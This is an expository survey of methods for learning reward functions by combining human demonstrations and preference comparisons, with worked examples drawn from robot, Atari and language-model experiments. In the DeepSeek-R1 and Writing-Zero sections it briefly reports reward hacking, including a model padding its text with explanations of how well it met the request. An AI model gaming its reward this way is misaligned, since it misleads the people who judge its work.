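Automatic labels treat every expert alike, whether she is a champion or a beginner. DemPref, a method for robots, lets the designer set how far to trust the demonstrations. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, developed it for cases where people can't supply thousands of comparisons. To need less data, they assume a much simpler reward than a neural network. A designer chooses a few features of a trajectory, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

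$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\Phi(\xi)$ is the list of its features, and $w$ is a vector of weights with norm at most 1. For a robot arm, the features were its average distance from the target, its average height above the table and its average distance from an obstacle. The features are given, so the robot learns only the weights. Its belief is a probability distribution over all possible weights, and at the start every set of weights is equally likely.

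The robot then treats the demonstration $\xi^D$ as the choice of somebody who tends to pick trajectories with high reward but makes mistakes:

$$P(\xi^D \mid w) \propto e^{\beta^D\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi^D)}.$$

The number $\beta^D$ is the designer's estimate of how reliable the expert is. At zero, the demonstration is random and gives no information about the reward, while at a high value the expert rarely errs. Multiplying the probability of the demonstration given weights $w$ by the initial belief gives the prior with which the robot starts asking questions. The robot then updates its belief after each answer, using the Bradley–Terry probability that a person with weights $w$ would give that answer.

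Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, extended the method and set $\beta^D$ to 0.02 in most of their experiments. Suppose only two sets of weights are possible, A and B, and they start out equally likely. If the demonstration's reward is 50 points higher under A than under B, the demonstration favors A by a factor of $e^{0.02 \times 50} = e \approx 2.7$. The person then prefers one trajectory to another. The preferred trajectory is one point better under A and one point worse under B, so this answer has a probability of 73% under A and 27% under B, which favors A by another factor of 2.7. The odds are now about 7.4 to 1, giving A a probability of 88%. With $\beta^D$ at 0.2, the demonstration alone would have put the odds at 22,000 to 1, and the person's answer would have barely changed the probabilities.

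Strictly, the probability of a demonstration should be divided by a sum over every trajectory the person could have produced, and this sum depends on the weights. DemPref leaves it out, so the belief favours weights that give the demonstration a high score, even if they give other trajectories higher scores.

In simulations by Palan and colleagues, one demonstration replaced many questions. They measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. By this measure, one demonstration and 10 questions worked as well as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task, and 20 with the robot arm. A planning program that knew the true reward produced the demonstrations, and a program also answered the questions.

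For the arm, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, so extra ones concentrated the robot's belief about the reward further from the truth. The formula makes this worse by treating demonstrations as independent, so a flaw shared by all three counts as three separate pieces of evidence.

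### How the robot chooses its questions

The Atari program picks clips at random, while DemPref searches for the most informative question. The 2019 version used an existing method called volume removal, which looks for pairs of trajectories where the robot's belief about the reward makes both answers equally likely. This seems sensible, since the robot learns little from a question whose answer it can predict.

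But Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical trajectories is a perfect question by this standard. The robot can't predict the answer, but learns nothing from it. Nearly identical trajectories cause the same problem in practice. For example, a car learning how fast to merge might ask its passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour.

They replace volume removal with information gain, which is the amount the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the weights. For a question $Q$ with answer $q$, it equals

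$$H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(q \mid w, Q)\right],$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The term on the left is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The term on the right is how uncertain the answer would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, and it is high when she finds the options hard to tell apart. With two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero.

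Suppose the two sets of weights from before are equally likely. If the trajectories differ by one point, in opposite directions under the two sets, a person would give the expected answer 73% of the time. The robot's uncertainty is 1 bit and the person's is 0.84 bits, so the gain is the difference, 0.16 bits. If the trajectories differ by three points, she gives the expected answer 95% of the time and the gain rises to about 0.72 bits. Questions that are easy to answer therefore score well without a separate rule favouring them.

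Palan and colleagues had tried another way to avoid useless questions, which they called iterated correction. The person ranks her own demonstration together with two new trajectories, and her favourite replaces the demonstration in the next question. This guarantees at least one reasonable option each time and lets the robot improve on the demonstration step by step.

Iterated correction helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task, 10 questions with the correction matched the results of well over 25 questions without it when the demonstration was poor, and of about 20 when it was good. Asking for a full ranking also helped by itself. The robot learned as much from a ranking of three trajectories as from a choice of the best of five.

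### The user studies

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref with 15 people and a real robot arm with seven joints. The participants had to teach the arm to get close to a target, stay low over the table and avoid hitting a block. They steered it with a keyboard. Each person trained the robot in two ways, in an order that varied between participants. One way used five demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations alone. The other used DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions, without iterated correction. The researchers chose these amounts so that both systems would learn a simulated user's reward about equally well.

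A policy was trained in simulation on each learned reward, then used to control the real arm in a new layout. Participants watched three runs from each system. They judged that DemPref did the task better and said they would rather use it again (p = 0.0201 for both), but they didn't find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the robot to produce each question.

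The robot trained on demonstrations alone often didn't reach for the target. Its reward put too much weight on staying away from the block, and in one of the test layouts the block was closer to the robot than in training. This result is awkward for the argument that rewards carry over to new situations better than copied actions do. A reward carries over only if the demonstrations are varied enough to separate the person's wishes from one another. In a single layout, a wide detour around the block fits both a mild dislike of collisions and an extreme one. A comparison that includes a trajectory passing close to the block and reaching the target can distinguish the two.

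The study supports adding comparisons to demonstrations. It doesn't show that adding a demonstration improves on comparisons alone, since no participant trained a robot without a demonstration. The claim that demonstrations add this benefit when people do the training therefore rests on simulations.

Bıyık and colleagues ran further studies to compare the two ways of choosing questions. Fifteen people took part in the simulated tasks (driving and tossing an object into baskets), and 12 worked with the real arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions, which the improved version of DemPref uses, as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that came from the information-gain rewards (p < 0.05).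 However, a later study that Bıyık and colleagues cite found that these easy questions can make people think the robot hasn't learned something it has.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

DemPref uses almost the same formula for demonstrations and comparisons. In both, the person picks a trajectory with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, and only the options differ. In a comparison she chooses between two trajectories on a screen, and in a demonstration she chooses among all the trajectories she could have produced. Jeon and colleagues (2020) call this reading reward-rational choice and apply it to human feedback in general. They treat each kind of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options that the designer must specify.

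Suppose a task allows only three trajectories, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In a comparison of the best two, the person picks the better one with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%. In a demonstration, she chooses from all three and produces the best with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0)$, or about 67%. The demonstration is evidence that the best trajectory beats both of the others, while the comparison is only evidence that it beats the one shown with it. A real task has an enormous number of trajectories, which explains how one demonstration can replace 20 comparisons.

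This also suggests why demonstrations can mislead. The formula assumes that the person could have produced any trajectory and chose the one demonstrated. But someone steering a seven-jointed arm with a keyboard can't produce most of the good trajectories, so a robot using the formula will infer from their clumsiness that they prefer clumsy movements. A low $\beta^D$ reduces this error by weakening the evidence from every demonstration. However, it weakens the informative parts as much as the misleading ones, because the same $\beta^D$ applies to a deliberate detour and to a slip on the keyboard.

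### One objective for both channels

DemPref depends on a short list of features, which nobody can write down for a task like answering questions in a conversation. The general objective of Li and colleagues makes the same use of the evidence with a neural network as the reward model. Training maximises

$$w_1\, L_1(\pi_\theta) + L_2(R_\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the reward model. The term $L_2$ covers the comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. The term $L_1$ is the log-probability of the expert's actions under $\pi_\theta$, the best policy for the current rewards (with a KL penalty).

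Behavioural cloning also maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, but it can change the policy in any way that fits them. Here, the policy must be the best one for some reward, so training can fit the demonstrations only by finding rewards that make the expert's behaviour a good choice.

Calculating how $L_1$ changes with the rewards looks hard, because every change in the rewards also changes the best policy. Li and colleagues show that it comes down to a simple difference:

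$$\nabla_\theta L_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau')\right].$$

Training raises the reward of the expert's trajectories $\tau$ and lowers the reward of the agent's own trajectories $\tau'$. If the agent behaves like the expert, the two changes cancel. Automatic labels also train the reward to rank the expert's clips above the agent's, but they use only the agent's earliest clips, and their effect never cancels.

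The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current rewards and adjusting the rewards using the demonstrations, the comparisons and trajectories drawn from the improved policy. Finding the best policy after each adjustment would take too long, so the algorithm uses the current one. Li and colleagues prove that this still converges under certain assumptions, but only to a point where small changes no longer improve the objective, so a better solution may exist elsewhere.

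### A case with two actions

A problem with two actions, A and B, shows the difference between training in sequence and training jointly. Suppose the expert chose A eight times and B twice, and the annotator preferred A in three of four comparisons.

In sequential training, the policy first learns to choose A over B 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1. The reward model then learns odds of 3 to 1 for A over B from the comparisons. With $\beta = 1$ in the KL-penalised objective, the final policy's odds are the product of the two, 12 to 1, so the agent chooses A about 92% of the time.

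In joint training, let $p$ be the probability that the policy chooses A. With only two options, the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring A is also $p$. If every demonstration and every comparison counts equally, the objective is

$$8\log p + 2\log(1-p) + 3\log p + \log(1-p) = 11\log p + 3\log(1-p).$$

This is largest at $p = 11/14$, or about 79%. Joint training pools the 14 choices as though they came from one person answering one question. Its result is between the 80% from the demonstrations and the 75% from the comparisons, while the result of sequential training exceeds both.

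Li and colleagues use an example to argue for pooling the demonstrations and comparisons. A and B are equally good, and the expert chose each of them 50 times, but A won six of ten comparisons by chance. Sequential training chooses A 60% of the time, as if the 100 demonstrations had not been used. Joint training chooses it 56 times in 110, or 51%, much closer to the correct 50%. Pooling also makes the estimate less variable because it uses more data than either channel provides alone.

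But the example assumes that the ideal policy chooses at random in proportion to how good the options are, as a fallible person would. If A really is better, the person would probably want the agent to choose it every time. The expert's two choices of B may have been mistakes, which the joint policy would repeat at about the same rate. Sequential training counts the demonstrations and comparisons as two separate reasons to favour A, so its policy becomes more decisive than either the expert or the annotator. This helps when the evidence is right, but is dangerous when the evidence favours A by luck. A designer who trusts the jointly learned reward could still train a more decisive policy on it afterwards.

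Pooling has a clearer advantage when the demonstrations leave out a good action. Suppose the expert never chose a third action, C, but C wins most of its comparisons. Sequential training multiplies C's starting probability, which is zero, so the agent never chooses C. In joint training, the comparisons alone can give C a high probability. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a very small starting probability has much the same effect.

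### Experiments with joint training

Li and colleagues compared joint training with the usual sequence on language models and simulated robots. Joint training did better in nearly all the tests, but several of those tests are weak evidence about human demonstrations.

The experiments with the smaller language models used a public dataset of comparisons between replies that other language models had written. The demonstrations were 10,000 of the preferred replies from this same dataset, so no expert wrote them. A separate reward model, trained by another group, scored the results.

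With a one-billion-parameter model and 5,000 comparisons, joint training received an average reward-model score of 1.17 and sequential training 0.71. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90. The gap was wider with fewer comparisons, as Li and colleagues had predicted. But a higher reward-model score doesn't establish that people would prefer the replies. The test also can't show whether human demonstrations contain information that comparisons lack, because its demonstrations were the preferred replies from comparisons.

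A simpler variant trained the policy directly on both datasets without a separate reward model. It scored 0.75 and 0.80, so it did worse than sequential training once there were 10,000 comparisons. Most of the gain in this test therefore seems to come from having the demonstrations help train a separate reward model, rather than just from using both datasets at once.

Experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model used about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons, drawn from different datasets. Joint training averaged 64.8% on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The best competing method was direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model. It averaged 63.2%, and more than half of the difference came from one test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The simpler variant did nearly as well as full joint training here,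 at 64.3%.

The clearest evidence about the reward itself comes from a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the better of two replies. The joint reward model was right 72.6% of the time on average, compared with 71.2% for one trained only on comparisons. The demonstrations changed what the reward model learned, but they improved accuracy only on reasoning questions, where the joint model scored 76.8% and the comparison-only model 69.2%. The joint model did slightly worse in both categories of ordinary chat and about the same on safety.

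In the robot tests, simulated bodies had to learn to hop, run or walk. Li and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward and saved copies along the way. The best copies supplied 10,000 samples as demonstrations, while poor and middling copies supplied 20,000 samples for the comparisons. Joint training started from a random policy but overtook sequential training, which started from behavioural cloning and hardly improved with reinforcement learning.

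This setup favours joint training. In the running task, the demonstrations earned an average of about 11,600 points and the preferred trajectories in the comparisons about 9,400. A reward model trained only on the comparisons had no examples of behaviour as good as that of the policy it was supposed to improve, but the joint reward model did. This is a weakness of sequential training on a fixed set of comparisons. The 2018 Atari agent had it to a lesser degree because its annotator kept comparing clips of the agent's latest play.

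LEOPARD, a method from August 2025, combines the channels by turning all the feedback into partial orderings, which rank some trajectories above others and leave the remaining pairs unranked. Demonstrations rank above the agent's own behaviour, much as they do with the automatic labels of 2018. In tests on four environments with 16 random seeds, no single mix of feedback was always the best. If demonstrations and comparisons are evidence about the same reward, having both should help in principle, but which one people should spend more time providing still depends on the task.

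### When the two losses pull against each other

Pooling the evidence can also make training worse. A 2023 method adds preferences to adversarial imitation learning, in which a network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The method trains one reward model on the discriminator's loss and a preference loss from the comparisons at the same time. According to *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the two losses interfere and make training unstable.

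The two losses can conflict when the agent finds a better way to do the task than the expert did. The annotator prefers the new behaviour, so the comparison loss raises its reward. But the discriminator classifies the behaviour as the agent's, so the discriminator loss lowers its reward. The losses can also conflict when the agent behaves exactly like the expert. The discriminator then can't distinguish the two, and its loss pushes all rewards towards the same value. Fitting the comparisons still requires different rewards, because some parts of the behaviour are better than others.

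Gao and colleagues say in one place that the interference destabilises training and in another only that the signals may conflict, so their paper is better evidence of a risk than of how often it occurs. The joint objective of Li and colleagues has a similar weakness, because its demonstration term also lowers the reward of the agent's behaviour relative to the expert's, even when the agent's behaviour is better. Li and colleagues can reply that both terms come from the same model of human choice. If the person does choose that way, with one reward in mind, the terms agree on average and any conflict is noise. If the expert and the annotator want different things, training settles on a compromise that depends on $w_1$.

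Gao and colleagues avoid the conflict by leaving only one loss. Their method trains the reward model on comparisons, and uses the demonstrations to decide which steps of a clip mattered. For every step $t$, it finds the most similar step in the demonstrations and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. The step then gets the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{-d_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the closest steps. For a clip of three steps at distances of 0, 1 and 2, with $\tau = 1$, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The Bradley–Terry formula then uses the weighted sum of the rewards in place of the plain sum. This gives the reward model a hint about which moments decided the annotator's answer.

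They tested the method on eight simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a box, with a single demonstration from a trained agent. With 100 comparisons, it had a higher success rate on six of the tasks than any of five methods that used comparisons alone. The largest gain was in closing the box, with 47% success against 17% for the next best method. Success rates varied widely between the five runs, often by more than ten percentage points, so the narrower wins mean little. Still, the gain from adding one demonstration is in line with the DemPref simulations.

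This method never directly labels the expert's behaviour as better than the agent's. The annotator's comparisons still determine which clip is preferred, so a poor expert does less harm than with automatic labels. However, the weights can miss the decisive moment. Suppose the annotator rejected a clip because the arm knocked something over, and the expert never did anything similar. That step is far from every demonstrated step, so it gets almost no weight. Training then attributes the annotator's choice to the steps that looked most like the expert's.

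## Whether an agent needs both channels

Both views assume the designer has both demonstrations and comparisons to combine. Each takes human time to collect, and they often come from different people, so a designer has good reason to find out whether one is enough.

### Comparisons alone

Comparisons may be the only choice for tasks that nobody can demonstrate. Besides the backflips, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated two-legged runner to move forward on one leg, using 800 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. They also used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an agent to drive level with the other cars in Enduro, an Atari racing game whose score rewards overtaking. The agent stayed almost exactly even with the other cars much of the time, though changes in the background disrupted its driving.

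On the simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic annotator did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward also rewards behavior that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent gets useful feedback sooner.

Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations to get past the start of training, when the agent's clips give the annotator little to judge. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, object that demonstrations are hard to obtain, and have the agent explore by itself instead. Before anyone compares any clips, the agent spends 10,000 steps collecting a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

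$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert.$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state of the simulated body, and $s_t^k$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the states the agent has already visited. The reward is about −2.3 if that neighbour is at a distance of 0.1, and about 0.7 if it is at a distance of 2. As the agent returns to a posture, the neighbours get closer and the reward falls, so the agent has to keep trying new ones. By the time the annotator starts work, the agent's memory holds a wide range of behaviour to compare. The agent then switches to the learned reward.

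With 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic annotator, this agent learned three running and walking tasks as well as the same algorithm did with the true reward. With the same number of comparisons, a version of Christiano's method did worse than its own algorithm did with the true reward. The new method also performed as well as training on the true reward in six robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues then judged comparisons themselves and taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 50 of them, while Christiano's 2017 method had used 900.

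Exploration accounts for only part of that reduction. The method also recomputes the rewards of all stored experience whenever the reward model changes, much as Ibarz and colleagues do. In a test on a four-legged robot, this recomputing alone improved performance a lot, and exploration improved it further. Exploration also helped on two of the three tasks when Lee and colleagues added it to Christiano's method.

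All of these tests used simulated bodies, where an agent that tries many postures will probably stumble on pieces of walking or reaching. Montezuma's Revenge is harder because the agent has to make a long series of correct moves before it sees anything new, and 10,000 steps is only about 11 minutes of play. Lee and colleagues didn't test Atari games, so their results support exploration as a source of varied clips, but not as a substitute for knowing how to get through a difficult game.

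### Demonstrations alone

Imitation alone is most likely to be enough when the expert is good, the recordings cover the situations the agent will meet, and the agent doesn't need to outperform the expert. A reward model would then mainly add another source of error, since reinforcement learning can exploit its mistakes. Private Eye comes closest to this case among the Atari games. The game tester's five recorded games all scored between 70,375 and 74,456, and Ibarz and colleagues note that even an agent with access to the real score has difficulty beating imitation there.

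A designer with only demonstrations can also learn a reward from them rather than just copy them. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) aims to align language models this way, without explicit human preferences.

However, plain imitation scored below the tester in all 42 Atari games that Hester and colleagues tried. When agents could learn from the real score, a Q-learning agent without demonstrations needed an average of 83 million steps to overtake a similar agent that had them. In games where an agent can find points by itself, demonstrations may therefore only save time.

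### Language models without a demonstration stage

More recent evidence against the need for demonstrations comes from language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning. Its reward came from automatic checks, not from people. A program compared the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or ran its code against tests. Other rules checked that the model had put its reasoning and its answer in the right format.

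For each question, the model writes 16 answers. Training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a weight of $(1 - 0.25)/0.43 \approx 1.7$, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

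On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues had left out demonstrations because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. People tend to omit checking and backtracking when they write out a solution, so a model that copies their solutions doesn't learn to do either.

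This is a strong case against needing demonstrations, but it is not evidence for or against needing preferences, because R1-Zero used neither channel. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for these tasks because they had found that a policy learns to exploit them in long training runs. The method therefore suits tasks where a program can recognise a correct answer, and comparisons are most useful for other tasks.

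R1-Zero also began with far more knowledge than an untrained Atari agent. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including much mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say this text included many examples of reasoning, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. In a sense, the pretraining data contained demonstrations, though nobody had recorded them for this purpose. The base model could already solve about one competition problem in six, so the groups of 16 answers often included a correct one to reinforce.

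R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues brought both channels back. They began by fine-tuning on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. The resulting model scored higher than R1-Zero on a test of following instructions (71.7% against 46.6%) but lower on the mathematics competition (59.0% against 77.9%). Further reinforcement learning and fine-tuning raised the mathematics score to 79.8%.

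The last round of training added a reward model trained on 66,000 comparisons labeled by another language model. This round raised the score on a chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, from 62.1% to 87.6%. Guo and colleagues used this reward only for the final 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable check, they relied on human-made demonstrations and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

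In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried the same shortcut on creative writing, where no program can check the answer. They skipped supervised fine-tuning of the base model and trained it directly with a reward model built from preference pairs. The reward model reads two texts, writes a critique and scores each text. During training, the algorithm picks one of the base model's own responses at random as a reference. Responses that beat the reference earn 1, and all others earn −1.

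Jia and colleagues found that the writer improved steadily and was less prone to reward hacking than one trained with an ordinary reward model. A common form of reward hacking was to append a long explanation of how well the text met the user's request. They measured improvement by a reward model's score, which is weaker evidence than readers' judgements would be. The writer had no examples of good writing to copy, but the reward model was first trained on demonstrations of judging. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model.

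### The nine Atari games

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tested whether an agent needs both channels by training agents from demonstrations alone, from comparisons alone, from both, and from both with the automatic labels that rank the expert's clips above the agent's. They took six of the nine games from the 2017 work on comparisons and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents have great difficulty exploring them on their own.

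Every agent except the pure imitator trained for 50 million steps, or about 39 days of continuous play. The annotator made 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons, depending on the schedule, starting with 500 in the longest and 83 in the shortest. Each setup had three runs, mostly with a synthetic annotator. The table gives average scores for the longest schedule, next to the tester's own scores.

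| Game | Tester | Length of demonstrations | Comparisons alone | Both, with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 43 min | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 12 min | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 47 min | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 37 min | no gain from more comparisons | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 20 min | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 20 min | 19 | 19 |
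| Private Eye | 72,415 | 12 min | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 84 min | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 64 min | 1,000 | 500 |

The scores come from 2018 algorithms, but the differences between games are still informative. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone taught the agent nothing, however many there were, because the agent didn't score any points and the annotator therefore had no scoring play to compare. R1-Zero would have had the same difficulty if its base model had never solved a problem.

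Demonstrations also helped greatly in Hero and Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference.

The agent's performance improved significantly with only 20% of the recordings, typically a single game, and with half of them its scores were similar to those with the full set. For Montezuma's Revenge, 20% is about four minutes of play. One recording may be enough to show the agent where the points are, and four more by the same player probably repeat much of what the first one shows.

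In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance. The tester played poorly, and every trained agent outscored the tester, including those trained without demonstrations. More comparisons raised the score only when the agent had no demonstrations. When it had them, the margin loss kept pushing it to imitate the tester, even though the learned reward favoured better driving. Ibarz and colleagues think demonstrations may have hurt performance in Seaquest too.

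Comparisons did harm in Private Eye, where agents trained on both channels fell far below pure imitation unless they also had automatic labels. With so many ties among the comparisons, reinforcement learning probably drew the policy away from the tester's route in pursuit of meaningless differences in reward. In the other eight games, adding comparisons to demonstrations beat imitation, and in six of them it did so at every schedule. (Ibarz and colleagues count only seven wins in their summary, where they refer to runs with about 1,000 comparisons.)

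No game in the table shows both the help with exploration and the better-than-expert play that Ibarz and colleagues had hoped to combine. The agent with both channels outscored the tester in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but the agent without demonstrations did at least as well in all three. In the four games where demonstrations helped most, the agent with both channels scored below the tester, reaching about 72% of the tester's score in Private Eye, 49% in Hero, 16% in Q\*bert and 9% in Montezuma's Revenge.

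The quality of the learned reward seems to be part of the reason. In Hero, Hester's algorithm scored 106,000 when trained on the game's own score, well above the tester's average and above the best of the tester's five games. Those runs were longer, and the agent received a reward at every step instead of relying on a model trained on less than 1% of its play. Still, they show that an agent that starts from demonstrations can outperform the demonstrator in a game that is hard to explore.

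In Seaquest, both channels together weren't enough. The player controls a submarine that has to surface for air, and the agent didn't learn to surface in any setup. Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty, and the agent could earn more by staying down and shooting than it lost through the penalty. The agent also didn't learn from the comparisons how much more the player earns by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface. The demonstrator averaged 74,374 points, about 150 times the agent's score.

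The learning algorithm also matters. For the agents without demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues used Q-learning, while Christiano and colleagues had earlier used a policy-gradient method. With 5,500 comparisons and no demonstrations, the older agent scored 13,000 in Q\*bert, close to the 14,000 that the newer one reached with 6,800 comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels. The apparent need for demonstrations in Q\*bert may therefore have been specific to Q-learning. In Beamrider, the older agent scored 10,000, more than twice the newer agent's score with demonstrations and automatic labels, but in Enduro it scored 0 and the newer one scored 1,600. The older results don't include Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where the evidence for demonstrations is strongest.

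### The cost in human time

An annotator who makes 750 comparisons an hour needs about an hour and a half to complete the shortest schedule and nine hours to complete the longest. The demonstrations for all nine games last 5.6 hours in total.

The Montezuma's Revenge demonstrations last 20 minutes. An annotator could make 250 more comparisons in that time, but they would not help in a game where 6,800 had no effect. In Q\*bert, an agent trained on demonstrations and the shortest schedule of comparisons, which together took just under three hours, beat one trained on nine hours of comparisons alone. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Enduro, however, 47 minutes of demonstrations made the result worse.

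These figures count an hour of the tester's time the same as an hour of a contractor's, and they leave out the practice needed to score 71,000 in Hero. Comparisons need much less skill, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 of them cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. For a task that only a few specialists can do, a designer might reasonably choose several more hours of comparisons over one hour of demonstrations, provided the agent can make some progress without demonstrations.

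Ibarz and colleagues also compared the setups across all nine games. They rescaled the scores in each game so that random play counts as 0 and the best result from any setup counts as 1. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, the agent's lowest score in any game was higher than its median score across games with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Combining demonstrations with comparisons thus gives some protection against complete failure, which matters to a designer who can't tell in advance whether a new task resembles Pong or Montezuma's Revenge. But a 1 on this scale can still be a poor score, as in Seaquest.

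### How long demonstrations should keep influencing the policy

Because demonstrations held the agent back in Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues tried gradually phasing out the margin loss. The agent did better in Enduro, but its performance in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell as the margin loss faded. They list the idea among their unsuccessful ones and do not report the size of the changes.

The demonstrations therefore did more than give the policy a good start. If that were all they did, an agent that had already learned the route through Montezuma's Revenge should have kept to it after the margin loss was removed. The expert's steps presumably stayed in the replay buffer, where the agent could still learn how much reward they led to, but this wasn't enough to preserve the behaviour.

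The difference between the games probably depends on how well the learned reward alone can sustain good play. In Enduro, the agent earns points continuously, at a rate that depends on the car's speed, so nearly every comparison contains some information about good driving. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learned reward is probably almost constant along much of the route, and without the margin loss, small errors in the estimated values can make the agent leave the route.

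A fixed timetable is therefore a bad way to decide when to drop the demonstrations. A better rule would be to weaken the margin loss once the annotator regularly prefers the agent's clips to the expert's. This would happen early in Enduro, but might never happen in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent reached 9% of the tester's score.

A stronger reward can also make it unnecessary to drop the demonstrations. Hester's algorithm keeps the margin loss throughout training, yet it scored 1,930 in Enduro with the game's own score as its reward. That is three times the tester's average and higher than any Enduro agent with a learned reward in the table. Longer training may account for some of this, but the result suggests that keeping the demonstrations throughout training does the most damage when the reward is too weak or inaccurate to outweigh them.

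Developers training language models face a similar choice about the KL penalty. InstructGPT's penalty always measures divergence from the model trained on human demonstrations. For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues made the penalty very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, the policy could therefore move as far from its starting point as the reward took it. They could do this because the reward came from checking the answer, which is much harder to exploit than a reward model.

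### The same comparison with language models

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) is the closest recent counterpart to the Atari experiments. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen trained each of two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on demonstrations alone, on a preference reward alone, and on both in sequence. The models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. The chat score in the table averages three benchmarks, one of which can go below zero, and the writing score comes from a separate creative writing test.

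| Training | Llama, chat | Qwen, chat | Llama, writing | Qwen, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −28.7 | −20.8 | 31.8 | 36.7 |
| Demonstrations alone | 11.5 | 18.8 | 75.1 | 69.5 |
| Preference reward alone | 15.6 | 29.0 | 49.0 | 54.0 |
| Both | 35.4 | 34.7 | 80.9 | 65.7 |

In chat, each channel helped a lot on its own, and using both worked best. Unlike the agent in Montezuma's Revenge, neither model needed demonstrations to make progress, because both could already produce answers worth judging. But the gains from the two channels partly overlapped. For Llama, demonstrations alone added about 40 points and the preference reward alone about 44, while the two together added 64.

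Adding demonstrations to the preference reward raised Llama's chat score by nearly 20 points but Qwen's by less than 6. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already tuned it more heavily for benchmarks like these, leaving less for demonstrations to teach. The three kinds of training ranked in the same order when the models answered without first writing out their reasoning.

In creative writing, demonstrations alone scored higher than the preference reward alone, by 26 points for Llama and 15 for Qwen. Perhaps a base model seldom produces anything like a good story, so the reward model has few good stories to reinforce. For Qwen, adding the preference reward to the demonstrations lowered the writing score by about 4 points, a much smaller loss than in Private Eye.

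Adding demonstrations also lowered Qwen's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, from 71.8% with the preference reward alone to 67.3% with both. Llama's score rose from 56.2% to 61.7%.

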